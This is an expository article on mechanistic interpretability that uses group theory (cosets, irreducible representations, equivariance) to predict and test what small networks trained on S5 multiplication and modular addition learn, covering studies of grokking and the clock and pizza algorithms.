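# Using a task's known symmetries to predict and verify what a neural network has learned

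## Background: groups, their representations and small trained networks

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out what procedure the network carries out. Training produces this procedure by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs are mostly right. Researchers can usually check their explanation of the procedure only against more observations of the same network.

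A task symmetry is a change to the input that either leaves the correct answer unchanged or alters it in a known way. For example, raising one term of a sum by 1 raises the total by 1. For some tasks, researchers can write these changes down exactly, and group theory, a mature branch of mathematics, describes the structures that fit them. Can researchers use these symmetries to predict what a trained network will contain, and to detect a wrong account of it?

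The second question comes from a dispute between two papers. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine reorderings of five objects and concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and concluded that the networks sort the reorderings into classes and keep track of those. Either method would give correct answers. Following the argument takes some algebra, most of which can be shown with groups small enough to write out in full.

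### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo. Combining any two elements gives another element of the set, and bracketing makes no difference, so (ab)c = a(bc). One element, the identity e, changes nothing, and every element a has an inverse a⁻¹ that undoes it. For example, the numbers 0 to n−1 form a group under addition modulo n, called the cyclic group Cₙ. In C₁₂, which is the arithmetic of a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, the identity is 0, and the inverse of 5 is 7. The counting numbers do not form a group under ordinary addition, because no counting number added to 5 gives 0.

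In Cₙ the order of the two terms does not matter. The smallest group where it does is S3, the six reorderings (permutations) of three objects. Three digits show where each permutation sends 1, 2 and 3, so 231 sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The six elements are 123 (the identity), 213, 132, 321, 231 and 312. The product ab means "do b, then a", so 213·132 = 231, whereas 132·213 = 312. The same construction on five objects gives S5, which has 120 elements and is the main test case for the networks discussed here. These groups of permutations are called symmetric groups, and Chughtai and colleagues chose one partly because every finite group is contained in one.

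A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. The set H = {123, 213} is a subgroup of S3 because it consists of the identity and the swap of 1 and 2, and doing the swap twice gives the identity. Multiplying every element of H by a fixed element g produces a coset, called a left coset gH if g is on the left and a right coset Hg if g is on the right.

| Left cosets of H | Shared property | Right cosets of H | Shared property |
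|---|---|---|---|
| 123, 213 | 3 goes to 3 | 123, 213 | 3 goes to 3 |
| 132, 312 | 3 goes to 2 | 132, 231 | 2 goes to 3 |
| 321, 231 | 3 goes to 1 | 321, 312 | 1 goes to 3 |

Either way, the cosets have equal size, never overlap and together cover the group. Each corresponds to a partial fact about a permutation, such as "3 goes to 2", and a network might plausibly store such facts.

A subgroup is normal if its left and right cosets coincide. In S3, the subgroup {123, 231, 312} is normal. It contains the even permutations, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce, and its only other coset contains the three odd ones. The cosets of a and b determine the coset of ab, just as an even number plus an odd number is always odd. For the subgroup H, the left cosets of a and b do not always determine the left coset of ab. Both 132 and 312 lie in the left coset "3 goes to 2", but 132·132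 = 123 and 312·312 = 231 lie in different left cosets. In a group where ab always equals ba, every subgroup is normal, which is one reason modular addition is an easier first case. In S5, the only normal subgroup besides the identity alone and the whole group is the group of even permutations. A network that relied on the cosets of any other subgroup of S5 would need a way around the problem that H shows.

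Conjugating a subgroup H by g means forming gHg⁻¹, which amounts to relabelling the objects being permuted. If g = 132, the subgroup H = {123, 213}, which swaps 1 and 2, becomes K = {123, 321}, which swaps 1 and 3. For any two conjugate subgroups, some right coset of one is also a left coset of the other. H and K share the coset {132, 231}, the permutations that send 2 to 3. Stander and colleagues' explanation depends on these shared cosets.

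### Representations, irreps and characters

A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). (In machine learning, "representation" instead means a network's internal encoding of its input.) Neural networks consist largely of matrix arithmetic, and Chughtai and colleagues conjecture that this makes matrices a natural way for networks to encode group elements.

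The cyclic group Cₙ has a simple representation as rotations of the plane. Element x is a rotation by the angle θ = 2πkx/n, whose 2-by-2 matrix has the rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Rotating by one angle and then another is the same as rotating by their sum, so multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their sum. The frequency k can be any whole number. On a 12-hour clock, k = 1 makes each hour a rotation of 30 degrees, and k = 5 makes it 150 degrees.

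S3 can be represented by 3-by-3 matrices that permute the three coordinates of a vector. These matrices leave any vector with three equal coordinates unchanged, so the representation splits into two smaller ones. The first is the trivial representation, which assigns the number 1 to every permutation. The second assigns each permutation a 2-by-2 matrix for one of the six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. Neither splits any further, so both are called irreducible representations, or irreps. S3 has a third irrep, the sign, which assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Every finite group has a finite list of irreps, and each of its representations is a combination of them.

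The character of a representation, written χ, is the trace of its matrix (the sum of the diagonal entries) as a function of the group element. A rotation through θ has character 2cos θ, which reaches its maximum of 2 at θ = 0. More generally, the character of a real d-dimensional representation never exceeds d, and equals d only where the matrix is the identity. A character can therefore be used to test whether x and y are the same element, by checking whether χ(xy⁻¹) equals d. The test is fully reliable only if the representation is faithful, meaning that different elements have different matrices. The triangle irrep of S3 is faithful, but the sign representation is not, so it can only establish that x and y are both even or both odd.

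The squares of the irreps' dimensions sum to the size of the group. For S3, that gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. S5 has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and their squares sum to 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120. The rule assumes that matrices may have complex entries, and Chughtai and colleagues note that it fails for the real rotation matrices of cyclic groups. For example, the real irreps of C5 are the trivial one and two kinds of two-dimensional rotation, so the squares sum to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 instead of 5. With complex entries, each rotation splits into two one-dimensional irreps, which gives five irreps of dimension 1 and the correct sum. For symmetric groups, real entries are enough for the rule to hold.

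The group Fourier transform makes it clearer what the squares count. The ordinary Fourier transform rewrites a recording of a chord, which is a long list of air pressures, as an amount of each frequency. A function on Cₙ, which assigns one number to each element, breaks up in the same way. On any other finite group, the irreps take the place of the frequencies. The component of a function f at the irrep ρ is the sum of f(g)ρ(g) over all elements g, which is a d-by-d matrix and so contains d² numbers. For a function on S5, the transform turns 120 values into 120 numbers arranged in seven matrices, and an inverse formula recovers the original function exactly.

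The block sizes also determine how much of a function's variation would fall in each irrep by chance. For a random function on S5, an irrep of dimension d holds on average d²/120 of the variation, or about 13 per cent if it is four-dimensional. Chughtai and colleagues report that their networks' embeddings are at these levels before training. If a trained network's weights lie almost wholly in one or two irreps, far more than chance would give, those are called its key irreps.

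Coset structure can also produce this kind of concentration, so the concentration is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, a function on S3 that depends only on where 3 goes is constant on the left cosets of H. Each coset contains one even and one odd permutation, so the function's sign component is zero. All of its variation therefore lies in the triangle irrep, even though its definition uses no matrices.

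### Invariance and equivariance

A function f, such as a neural network, is equivariant to a group if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every input x and group element g. This means that transforming the input transforms the output by a matching fixed rule. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) formally describes invariance as the special case where g leaves the output unchanged.

*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates invariance and equivariance with a shifted photograph. If the cat in the photograph moves three pixels to the left, the label "cat" should stay the same, so classification is invariant. A segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the cat, should move with it, so segmentation is equivariant. An equivariant output need not transform in the same way as the input. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of a layer whose activity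 pattern slides sideways when the input image rotates, by a distance that depends on the angle. Checking only for rotated activity would miss this equivariance.

Addition modulo 12 also has both properties. Adding 1 to the first term adds 1 to the answer (equivariance), and adding 1 to the first term while subtracting 1 from the second leaves the answer unchanged (invariance). Multiplication in any group is equivariant in each of its two inputs separately, a property called bi-equivariance.

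These are facts about the task, and a network that performs the task perfectly must reproduce them between its input and its output. If a complete layer gave identical activations for an input and its transformed version, every later layer would too, so no complete layer can be invariant when the answer must change. The task does not otherwise determine how the inner layers respond to the transformation, but designers can build the symmetry into them. For example, convolutional image networks apply the same small filter at every position, which makes each convolutional layer equivariant to shifts.

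### The standard network and how it trains

The network in the S5 experiments has no symmetry built in. Its two inputs, a and b, are arbitrary labels, each a list of 120 numbers with a single 1 and the rest zeros, so the inputs contain no information about how permutations are related. An embedding, a trainable table of vectors, turns each label into 256 numbers. The left and right inputs have separate embeddings because order matters in S5. A hidden layer of 128 neurons combines the two vectors, and each neuron applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the 128 results into 120 logits, one score for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

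Everything before the ReLU is linear, so each hidden neuron computes ReLU(L(a) + R(b)), where L depends only on the left input and R only on the right. The ReLU is the only step that combines the two inputs nonlinearly. L and R are functions on the group, with one value per element, so researchers can apply the group Fourier transform to them directly or check whether they are constant on cosets.

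The multiplication table of S5 has 14,400 entries. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on a random 40 per cent of them and tested on the other 8,640. A network that had only memorised its training examples would do no better than chance on the test entries, so high accuracy there means it has found some general rule.

Networks tend to learn that rule late in training. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described this pattern, called grokking, in which a network fits its training examples, keeps failing on unseen ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. In Chughtai and colleagues' main run, the network memorised the training data after about 2,000 passes through it, but test error dropped sharply only after roughly 87,000. Grokking does not by itself indicate group structure, since Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in tasks with images,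 language and molecules. It is useful here because a network that has finished grokking often contains a clean mechanism with little memorisation left around it.

Studies of such mechanisms often use ablation, which removes part of a network's weights or activations to measure the effect on performance. If a proposed explanation of the mechanism is correct, removing the parts identified as essential should ruin accuracy, and removing the parts identified as noise should not reduce it. A failure of either prediction would be evidence against the explanation.

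A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, fitted to predict some property of the input, for example whether a permutation is even. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, warns that a probe that predicts a property may only be measuring something correlated with it. To show that the network uses the property, one has to intervene, for instance by replacing the component of the activations that the probe measures with its value from a different input and checking whether the answer changes.

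### What exact symmetry adds

Most concepts that interpretability researchers look for are imprecisely defined. Levine's example is refusal, where a chat model declines a request and there is no single ground truth for how it ought to behave. If researchers report a "refusal direction" in a network and the match is loose, they can broaden the definition of refusal to fit. Levine calls algebra "a cleaner laboratory". S5 has seven irreps, with known matrices and known chance levels. Mathematicians had settled all of that long before anyone trained a network on S5, so a claim that a neuron carries a given irrep can turn out to be plainly false.

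The candidates are fixed, but there can be many of them, because they include subgroups as well as irreps. S5 has 156 subgroups and seven irreps, and S6 has 1,455 subgroups and eleven irreps. A longer list makes an accidental match more likely, so a match has to be closer to be strong evidence. Group theory can also prove that a proposed method would multiply permutations correctly, but only measurement can show that a trained network uses it. The theory does not yet predict which irreps a particular training run will select. Levine writes that this "is still something we discover after the fact".

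## Writing down the symmetry and deriving predictions

### From the task to a formula for the logits

Suppose a network receives two group elements, x and y, and must output their product, xy. Multiplying x on the left by g and y on the right by h changes the product to (gx)(yh), which equals g(xy)h because group multiplication is associative. So if the correct answer was z, it becomes gzh. This is true for every g and h in the group. S5 has 120 elements, so multiplication in S5 has 120 × 120 = 14,400 task symmetries of this kind.

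The network does not output z directly. It gives a logit to every candidate answer, and f(z | x, y) will stand for the logit of z on the inputs x and y. In a fully symmetric network, the logits move with the answer:

f(gzh | gx, yh) = f(z | x, y).

Now choose g = x⁻¹ and h = y⁻¹. Both inputs become the identity e, and the candidate becomes x⁻¹zy⁻¹:

f(z | x, y) = f(x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | e, e).

The right-hand side depends only on the group element u = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so we can write it as F(u). Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, call functions of this form bi-equivariant. The element u equals e exactly when z is the correct answer.

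For S3, the 36 input pairs and 6 candidates give 216 logits, which the symmetry reduces to the 6 values of F. For S5, it reduces 1,728,000 logits to 120. In S3, for example, the inputs 213 and 132 have the product 231. Both inputs are their own inverses, so the wrong candidate 312 gives u = 213·312·132 = 312. The logit of 312 for these inputs must therefore equal its logit when both inputs are the identity. A fully symmetric network is either right on every input or wrong on every input, because the same values of F decide each case. Wu and colleagues' accuracy guarantee relies on this.

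The symmetry does not determine F. In S3, F could be the character of the triangle irrep, which is 2 at the identity, 0 at the three swaps and −1 at the other two elements. It could also be the number of objects that z and xy send to the same place, which is 3, 1 and 0 respectively. Computing this number requires only facts such as "3 goes to 2", which correspond to cosets, not irrep matrices. The number is always 1 more than the character, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. The same is true in S5 for one of the four-dimensional irreps. A network that multiplies matrices and a network that tracks cosets can therefore behave identically on every input, and we could distinguish them only by examining their internals.

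### Four levels of prediction

Researchers can test for the symmetry at four levels.

| Level | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Logits with the same x⁻¹zy⁻¹ are equal | Large differences among those logits |
| Weights | The weights concentrate on a few irreps | Irrep shares near chance, or accuracy that survives the removal of the key irreps |
| Activations | Changing an input multiplies the hidden activations by a known matrix, so applying that matrix by hand changes the answer in a predictable way | An edited network that keeps its old answer or gives an unrelated one |
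| Training runs | Across many random starts, each feature appears with a predicted frequency | Frequencies that differ from the prediction by more than chance allows |

The prediction about outputs is stricter than perfect accuracy. A network is perfectly accurate if the right candidate always has the highest logit, even if its confidence varies between products. Full symmetry also requires its confidence to be the same for every product. In S5, each value of F predicts a single value for 14,400 logits, so the spread among those logits measures how far the network departs from the symmetry. Wu and colleagues report that trained networks are approximately bi-equivariant, although the architecture doesn't require it.

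The test rules out one kind of memorisation. A network that had stored only its training examples, which make up 40 per cent of the table, would fail because the symmetry links those examples to entries outside the training set.

A complete lookup table, however, passes perfectly. We can build one from the same parts as the standard network, with one hidden neuron for each of the 14,400 entries. The neuron for the entry (a, b) has L equal to 1 at a and 0 elsewhere, and R equal to 0 at b and −1 elsewhere. Then ReLU(L(x) + R(y)) is 1 if the inputs are a and b, and 0 otherwise, and the neuron adds this value to the logit of ab. The correct answer always scores 1 and every other candidate scores 0, so the logits depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Yet the table only stores answers and has no method for multiplying permutations. The standard network's 128 hidden neurons are too few for this design, but the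 example shows that networks with very different internals can produce symmetric outputs.

### Why finding irreps proves nothing by itself

Suppose a researcher applies the group Fourier transform to a neuron's weights and finds the triangle irrep of S3. This would be no discovery, because every function on a group is a sum of irrep parts. For example, here are six numbers chosen without any pattern in mind, one for each element of S3:

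| | 123 | 213 | 132 | 321 | 231 | 312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Trivial part | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sign part | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle part | 4 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

The trivial part is the average of all six numbers. The sign part is how far the average over even permutations lies above the overall average, and the triangle part is what remains. Leaving out the trivial part, the triangle part contains 89 per cent of the squared variation. This is not much more than the 80 per cent that random numbers would give on average, since the triangle irrep accounts for four of the five remaining dimensions.

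The testable claim is that a trained network uses few irreps. A neuron in the S5 network has 120 left-hand weights, one for each group element. If they all lie in a single four-dimensional irrep, only 16 numbers are free, and 104 independent combinations of the weights must be zero. That would be very unlikely to happen by accident.

The lookup table fails this test because each of its L functions is 1 at a single element and 0 elsewhere. The share of such a function in an irrep of dimension d is exactly d²/120, the chance level. Concentration on a few irreps is therefore evidence against a lookup table. But coset tracking can also produce this concentration, so it does not show that the network multiplies matrices.

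### Task symmetry and parameter symmetry

Weights are also hard to read because many different settings of them compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys parameter symmetries, which in their strictest form are changes to the weights that leave every output unchanged. These usually come from the architecture, whereas task symmetries come from the task and change the input.

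Task symmetries and parameter symmetries can both involve permutations, which makes them easy to confuse. If we shuffle the 128 hidden neurons along with their connections, the network still computes the same function. This is a parameter symmetry, and it is unrelated to the permutations of five objects that the network multiplies. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones is another parameter symmetry.

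Linear layers allow much more thorough scrambling. In the S5 network, we could multiply every 256-number embedding vector by any invertible matrix, and multiply the next layer's weights by the inverse. The embedding's coordinates might then look like noise, but the network's outputs would stay the same. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by studying the product of the embedding and the next layer's weights, which gives the functions L and R. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, so scrambling can't introduce a new irrep, though it can change the shares of those already present.

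Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, show how much a network's hidden activations can vary while its function stays fixed. They trained networks with two ReLU neurons on XOR, a task where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. They then enlarged the networks without changing their functions, for instance by adding neurons with zero output weight. For each network, they measured how similar the hidden activations were for every pair of inputs, then correlated these similarities between networks. The correlation could be near zero for networks that computed exactly the same function and high for networks that computed different ones.

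Theiss and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest overall size removes this freedom. Training that penalises large weights moves a network towards this minimum but may not reach it. Matching activations are therefore weak evidence that two networks work alike unless one also checks which neurons affect the output.

### When hidden activations must follow the symmetry

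A network's output can respect a symmetry even when its hidden layers do not. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) gives a simple example with two inputs and one hidden neuron, whose activation depends only on the first input. The neuron's output weight is zero, so the network always outputs 0, and swapping the inputs makes no difference. But after the swap, the hidden activation depends on what was originally the second input, and no fixed rule can compute the new activation from the old one. Setting the neuron's incoming weights to zero as well gives a network with the same outputs that is symmetric at every layer.

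Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that such cases are the exception if the weights are identifiable. Weights are identifiable if any two settings that compute the same function differ only by a change of hidden coordinates, such as a reordering of neurons. To allow for inactive and duplicate neurons, they require identifiability only of the network that remains after those neurons are removed.

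The idea behind the theorem is to connect the two kinds of symmetry. If a network is symmetric, transforming its input by g and undoing the effect at the output leaves its overall function unchanged. The first and last layers can absorb these two steps into their weights, which gives a second setting of the weights for the same function. By identifiability, some change of hidden coordinates connects the two settings, and that change is how g acts on the hidden layer.

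Mathematicians have proved identifiability for networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, but have only partial results for ReLU. One obstacle is the identity ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, which lets a pair of neurons pass a signal through unchanged.

Shahverdi and colleagues showed this effect in small networks trained to reproduce photographs, with a penalty for treating mirror images differently. They fitted a matrix to convert the first layer's activations for an input into those for its mirror image, then tested it on new inputs. The median relative error was 0.029 with tanh and 0.40 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that satisfies the same identity. After one more linear layer, the GELU error fell to 0.11. The S5 network uses ReLU, so we need to measure whether its hidden layer follows the symmetry.

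If it does, the matrix is constrained. As Bökman and Kahl explain, ReLU is compatible only with matrices that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. A 30-degree rotation does not have this form, but a network can still represent one. For example, twelve neurons could each respond most strongly to a different hour on a clock face. Adding 1 to the input rotates the underlying point by 30 degrees, and each neuron's activity moves to the next neuron. The rotation matrix describes this change before the ReLU, and a permutation of the neurons describes it afterwards.

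The prediction has little content unless it specifies the matrix in advance. The S5 network's embedding assigns a 256-number vector to each of 120 elements. If those vectors were random, they would almost certainly be linearly independent, so for any g, some matrix would send the vector of every x to the vector of gx. Even an untrained network would pass a test that checked only whether such a matrix exists. The hidden layer of the lookup table would also pass, because changing the inputs from (x, y) to (gx, yh) just activates a different neuron. A better test uses the matrix ρ(g) of a particular key irrep, or fits a matrix on some inputs and tests it on others, as Shahverdi and colleagues did.

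The most direct test is to multiply the part of the activations that encodes x by ρ(g). The network should then answer gxy instead of xy, for every x and y. The edit has to cover all the key irreps, because any irreps left unedited would still encode the old answer.

Unlike a probe, an edit can show that the network uses what its activations encode. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, caution that even a successful intervention does not show that the mechanism is the only one, or that the result extends to untested inputs. In S5, researchers can at least avoid the second problem by testing all 14,400 input pairs.

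### Predictions across training runs

One trained network is enough to test the predictions about outputs, weights and activations, but testing a predicted frequency takes many. Suppose a theory implies that half of all training runs will use a certain irrep. A single run that doesn't use it is no evidence against the theory. If the theory is right, the number of runs that use the irrep in a set of 100 independent runs should fall between about 40 and 60 roughly 95 per cent of the time, so a count of 80 would be strong evidence against the theory.

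Levine poses an open problem for the general case, which is to find the probability that training selects each irrep as a function of the network's width and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Proofs exist for simplified models of training. For example, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that training in one such model is equally likely to select each non-trivial irrep.

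### A theorem that forces weights to form irreps

So far, the symmetry of the task has given reasons to look for irreps in the weights, but no guarantee that they will be there. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, prove that under certain conditions they must be. The input to their network is a signal on a finite group, meaning one number for each element, such as the brightness at twelve points around a circle. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights and adds up the results. The weights are complex, and a unit's weight for each element can be a d-by-d matrix instead of a single number. The theorem makes three assumptions:

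- **Invariance.** Shifting the signal by any group element leaves the network's output unchanged, whatever the signal. Shifting the signal must also be equivalent to shifting the weights the opposite way, as it is for a weighted sum.
- **Unitary symmetries.** If two settings of the weights compute the same function, and each unit's weights have the same overall size in both, then the settings differ only by a unitary matrix for each unit. Unitary matrices are the complex counterpart of rotations and reflections.
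- **Spanning.** Weighted sums of a unit's weight matrices can produce every d-by-d matrix. If d = 1, this only means that the weights are not all zero.

Each unit's weights therefore form an irrep, up to a fixed matrix: Wᵢ(g) = Wᵢ′ρᵢ(g)⁻¹, where ρᵢ is a unitary irrep and Wᵢ′ does not depend on g.

The proof starts by shifting the weights by g. By invariance, this leaves the function unchanged. It also preserves the size of the weights, so by the second assumption there is a unitary matrix ρᵢ(g) that has the same effect as the shift. Shifting by h and then by g is the same as shifting by gh. Because the weights span all matrices, it follows that ρᵢ(gh) = ρᵢ(g)ρᵢ(h), so ρᵢ is a representation. The spanning assumption also prevents ρᵢ from splitting into smaller representations.

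For signals on a 12-hour clock, a unit with d = 1 must have weights proportional to e^(−2πikg/12) for some whole number k. Shifting the signal then rotates the unit's weighted sum in the complex plane without changing its absolute value.

Ordinary networks depart from these assumptions. Their weights are real, which Marchetti and colleagues list as a limitation of the theory. They show that the second assumption holds for a class of deep networks, but only when the group is commutative, the first-layer weight vectors are at right angles to one another, and the activation function is smooth and curved at zero. S5 is not commutative, training does not force the weight vectors to meet at right angles, and ReLU has a corner at zero.

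The dimension of the weights is another obstacle in S5. Each neuron has a single number as its weight for each group element, so d = 1 and the theorem could only produce one-dimensional irreps. The only ones S5 has are the trivial and sign irreps, which are not enough to multiply permutations. To use a four-dimensional irrep, the standard network has to spread it over several neurons, and the theorem does not cover this.

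Replacing (x, y) by (xg⁻¹, gy) leaves xy the same, so the task has an invariance even though the answer changes when x or y changes alone. Marchetti and colleagues extend their theorem to inputs like these, which consist of several copies of the group. But the theorem requires invariance for every signal, while a trained network is only approximately invariant and is trained only on inputs that encode each element with a single 1. The spanning assumption is easy to satisfy when d = 1.

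The theorem also does not predict that a network will use few irreps. Marchetti and colleagues prove that if the weights are orthonormal up to an overall scale, the network contains the complete Fourier transform, with every irrep present once. The theorem predicts one irrep per unit, so the small number of key irreps in S5 networks needs some other explanation.

Marchetti and colleagues tested the theory on networks designed to fit it. They trained each one to give the same output for a signal and a shifted copy, and added a term to keep the weights close to orthonormal. They helped the networks by building in the dimensions of the group's irreps, but did not supply the group's multiplication table. They then reconstructed the table from the weights by taking gh to be the element whose weights were closest to the product of the weights for g and h. This gave the correct table for C₆, S₃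 and a commutative group of eight elements. When they added random noise to the training data, most of the 20 runs still recovered the table until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.5.

The theorem fits ordinary networks most closely when the group is cyclic, because each complex irrep of a cyclic group assigns a single complex number to each element. A network with real weights can use a cosine and a sine of the same frequency in place of each complex exponential.

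## A first worked test: addition modulo a number

### The predicted formula

Addition modulo a prime p is multiplication in the cyclic group Cₚ, written with plus signs. A fully symmetric network therefore gives candidate c a logit that depends only on the error d = c − a − b, which is 0 for the correct answer. Apart from the trivial irrep, the real irreps of Cₚ are the rotations with frequencies k = 1 to (p − 1)/2, and each contributes a wave in d. A wave is most useful if it peaks at d = 0, which makes it a cosine. The predicted logit is then a weighted sum of the rotations' characters:

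2cos(2πkd/p) = 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

If the network concentrates on a few irreps, the sum contains only a few values of k, the key frequencies.

To compute this sum, the network needs the cosine and sine of 2πka/p and 2πkb/p, so the embedding should contain these waves. Each key frequency should arrange the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle. With several key frequencies, the numbers should lie on a closed curve that winds around a torus (a product of circles). *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives the same shape from the commutativity and associativity of addition, after extending addition to the points between whole numbers.

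### Seven numbers by hand

For p = 7 there are three frequencies, and the scores fit in a small table. Errors of +1 and −1 score the same because the cosine is symmetric.

| Frequencies used | d = 0 (correct) | d = ±1 | d = ±2 | d = ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.247 | −0.445 | −1.802 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.445 | −1.802 | 1.247 |
| 3 | 2 | −1.802 | 1.247 | −0.445 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 0.802 | −2.247 | −0.555 |
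| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Frequency 1 alone always gives the right answer, but the correct answer scores 2 and the closest wrong answers score 1.247, a lead of only 0.753. Doubling the weight on frequency 1 would raise the lead to 1.506. Adding frequency 2 instead raises it to 3.198, because an error of 1 is a larger angle on the second circle than on the first. Training rewards a large lead and penalises large weights, so combining frequencies is better than increasing the weight on one.

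The advantage grows with p. For p = 113, the correct answer scores 2 on any single frequency and its nearest rival scores 1.997.

The last row of the table lists another symmetry, which is multiplying a, b and c by the same non-zero number. This keeps a correct sum correct but turns each frequency into a different one. A network that respected both this symmetry and the shifts would have to weight all frequencies equally, and would then give every wrong answer the same score. A network with a few key frequencies respects the shifts but not the scaling. Not all of the task's symmetries therefore carry over to the network, and the derivation so far does not show which ones will.

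### The first detailed match

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of account on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which takes a, b and an equals sign as input. At the position of the equals sign, an attention layer averages the vectors for a and b in proportions that depend on the input. A hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons follows. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on the rest. The network grokked after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

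They proposed that the network works in three steps. Write w for 2πk/113, where k is a key frequency.

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these values to obtain cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching formula for the sine.
3. The output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) for each c, and add up the results for all key frequencies.

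The weights closely matched this account. Of the 56 possible frequencies, six were noticeable in the embedding and five mattered in later layers: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Waves at these five frequencies reproduced the matrix from neurons to logits with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size. In random weights, five frequencies would hold about 9 per cent of the variation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single-frequency formula explained over 85 per cent of the variance in activation.

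The logits are the most direct test of the symmetry. A sum of five cosines in a + b − c, with five fitted coefficients, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the 1.44 million logits. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 10 and the next-best answer scores 5.18. With a single frequency at five times the weight, the correct answer would still score 10, but the next-best would score 9.98.

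Ablation showed that the network depends on these five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the logits substantially raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five cut the loss by 70 per cent, so the other components were noise. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions of neuron activity that feed the five waves, the network did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability.

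Nanda and colleagues then used the key frequencies to look back over training. Restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the key frequencies in its logits, and excluded loss measures how well it does on the training pairs without them. Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which shows that the network was building the general method even though ordinary test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Both measures need the key frequencies of the finished network, so they can explain the drop in test loss only after it has happened. Nanda and colleagues note that they cannot predict when the drop will come.

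### The same frequencies, a different computation

The weak point of this account was its second step, the multiplication. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. One version had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so the network could only add the vectors for a and b before the ReLU layer. Both versions learned circular embeddings and reached perfect accuracy, but they appeared to combine the inputs differently.

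Zhong and colleagues call Nanda and colleagues' procedure the clock. It adds two angles, as we do to work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Their alternative, the pizza, takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle.

On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint for 1 + 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The midpoint for 6 + 10, which also equals 4, lies in the opposite direction, toward 8 o'clock. All pairs that sum to 4 have their midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, and each answer has its own line. The network has to find the line nearest to the midpoint, which amounts to cutting the disc into slices.

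The algebra shows how a ReLU network can do it. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

so its direction gives half the angle we want, and may point the wrong way along the line. Absolute values fix both problems, because they ignore the sign and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting logit is approximately

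|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart a and b are. The second is the clock's formula. For 5 + 11, the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and gives no information about the answer.

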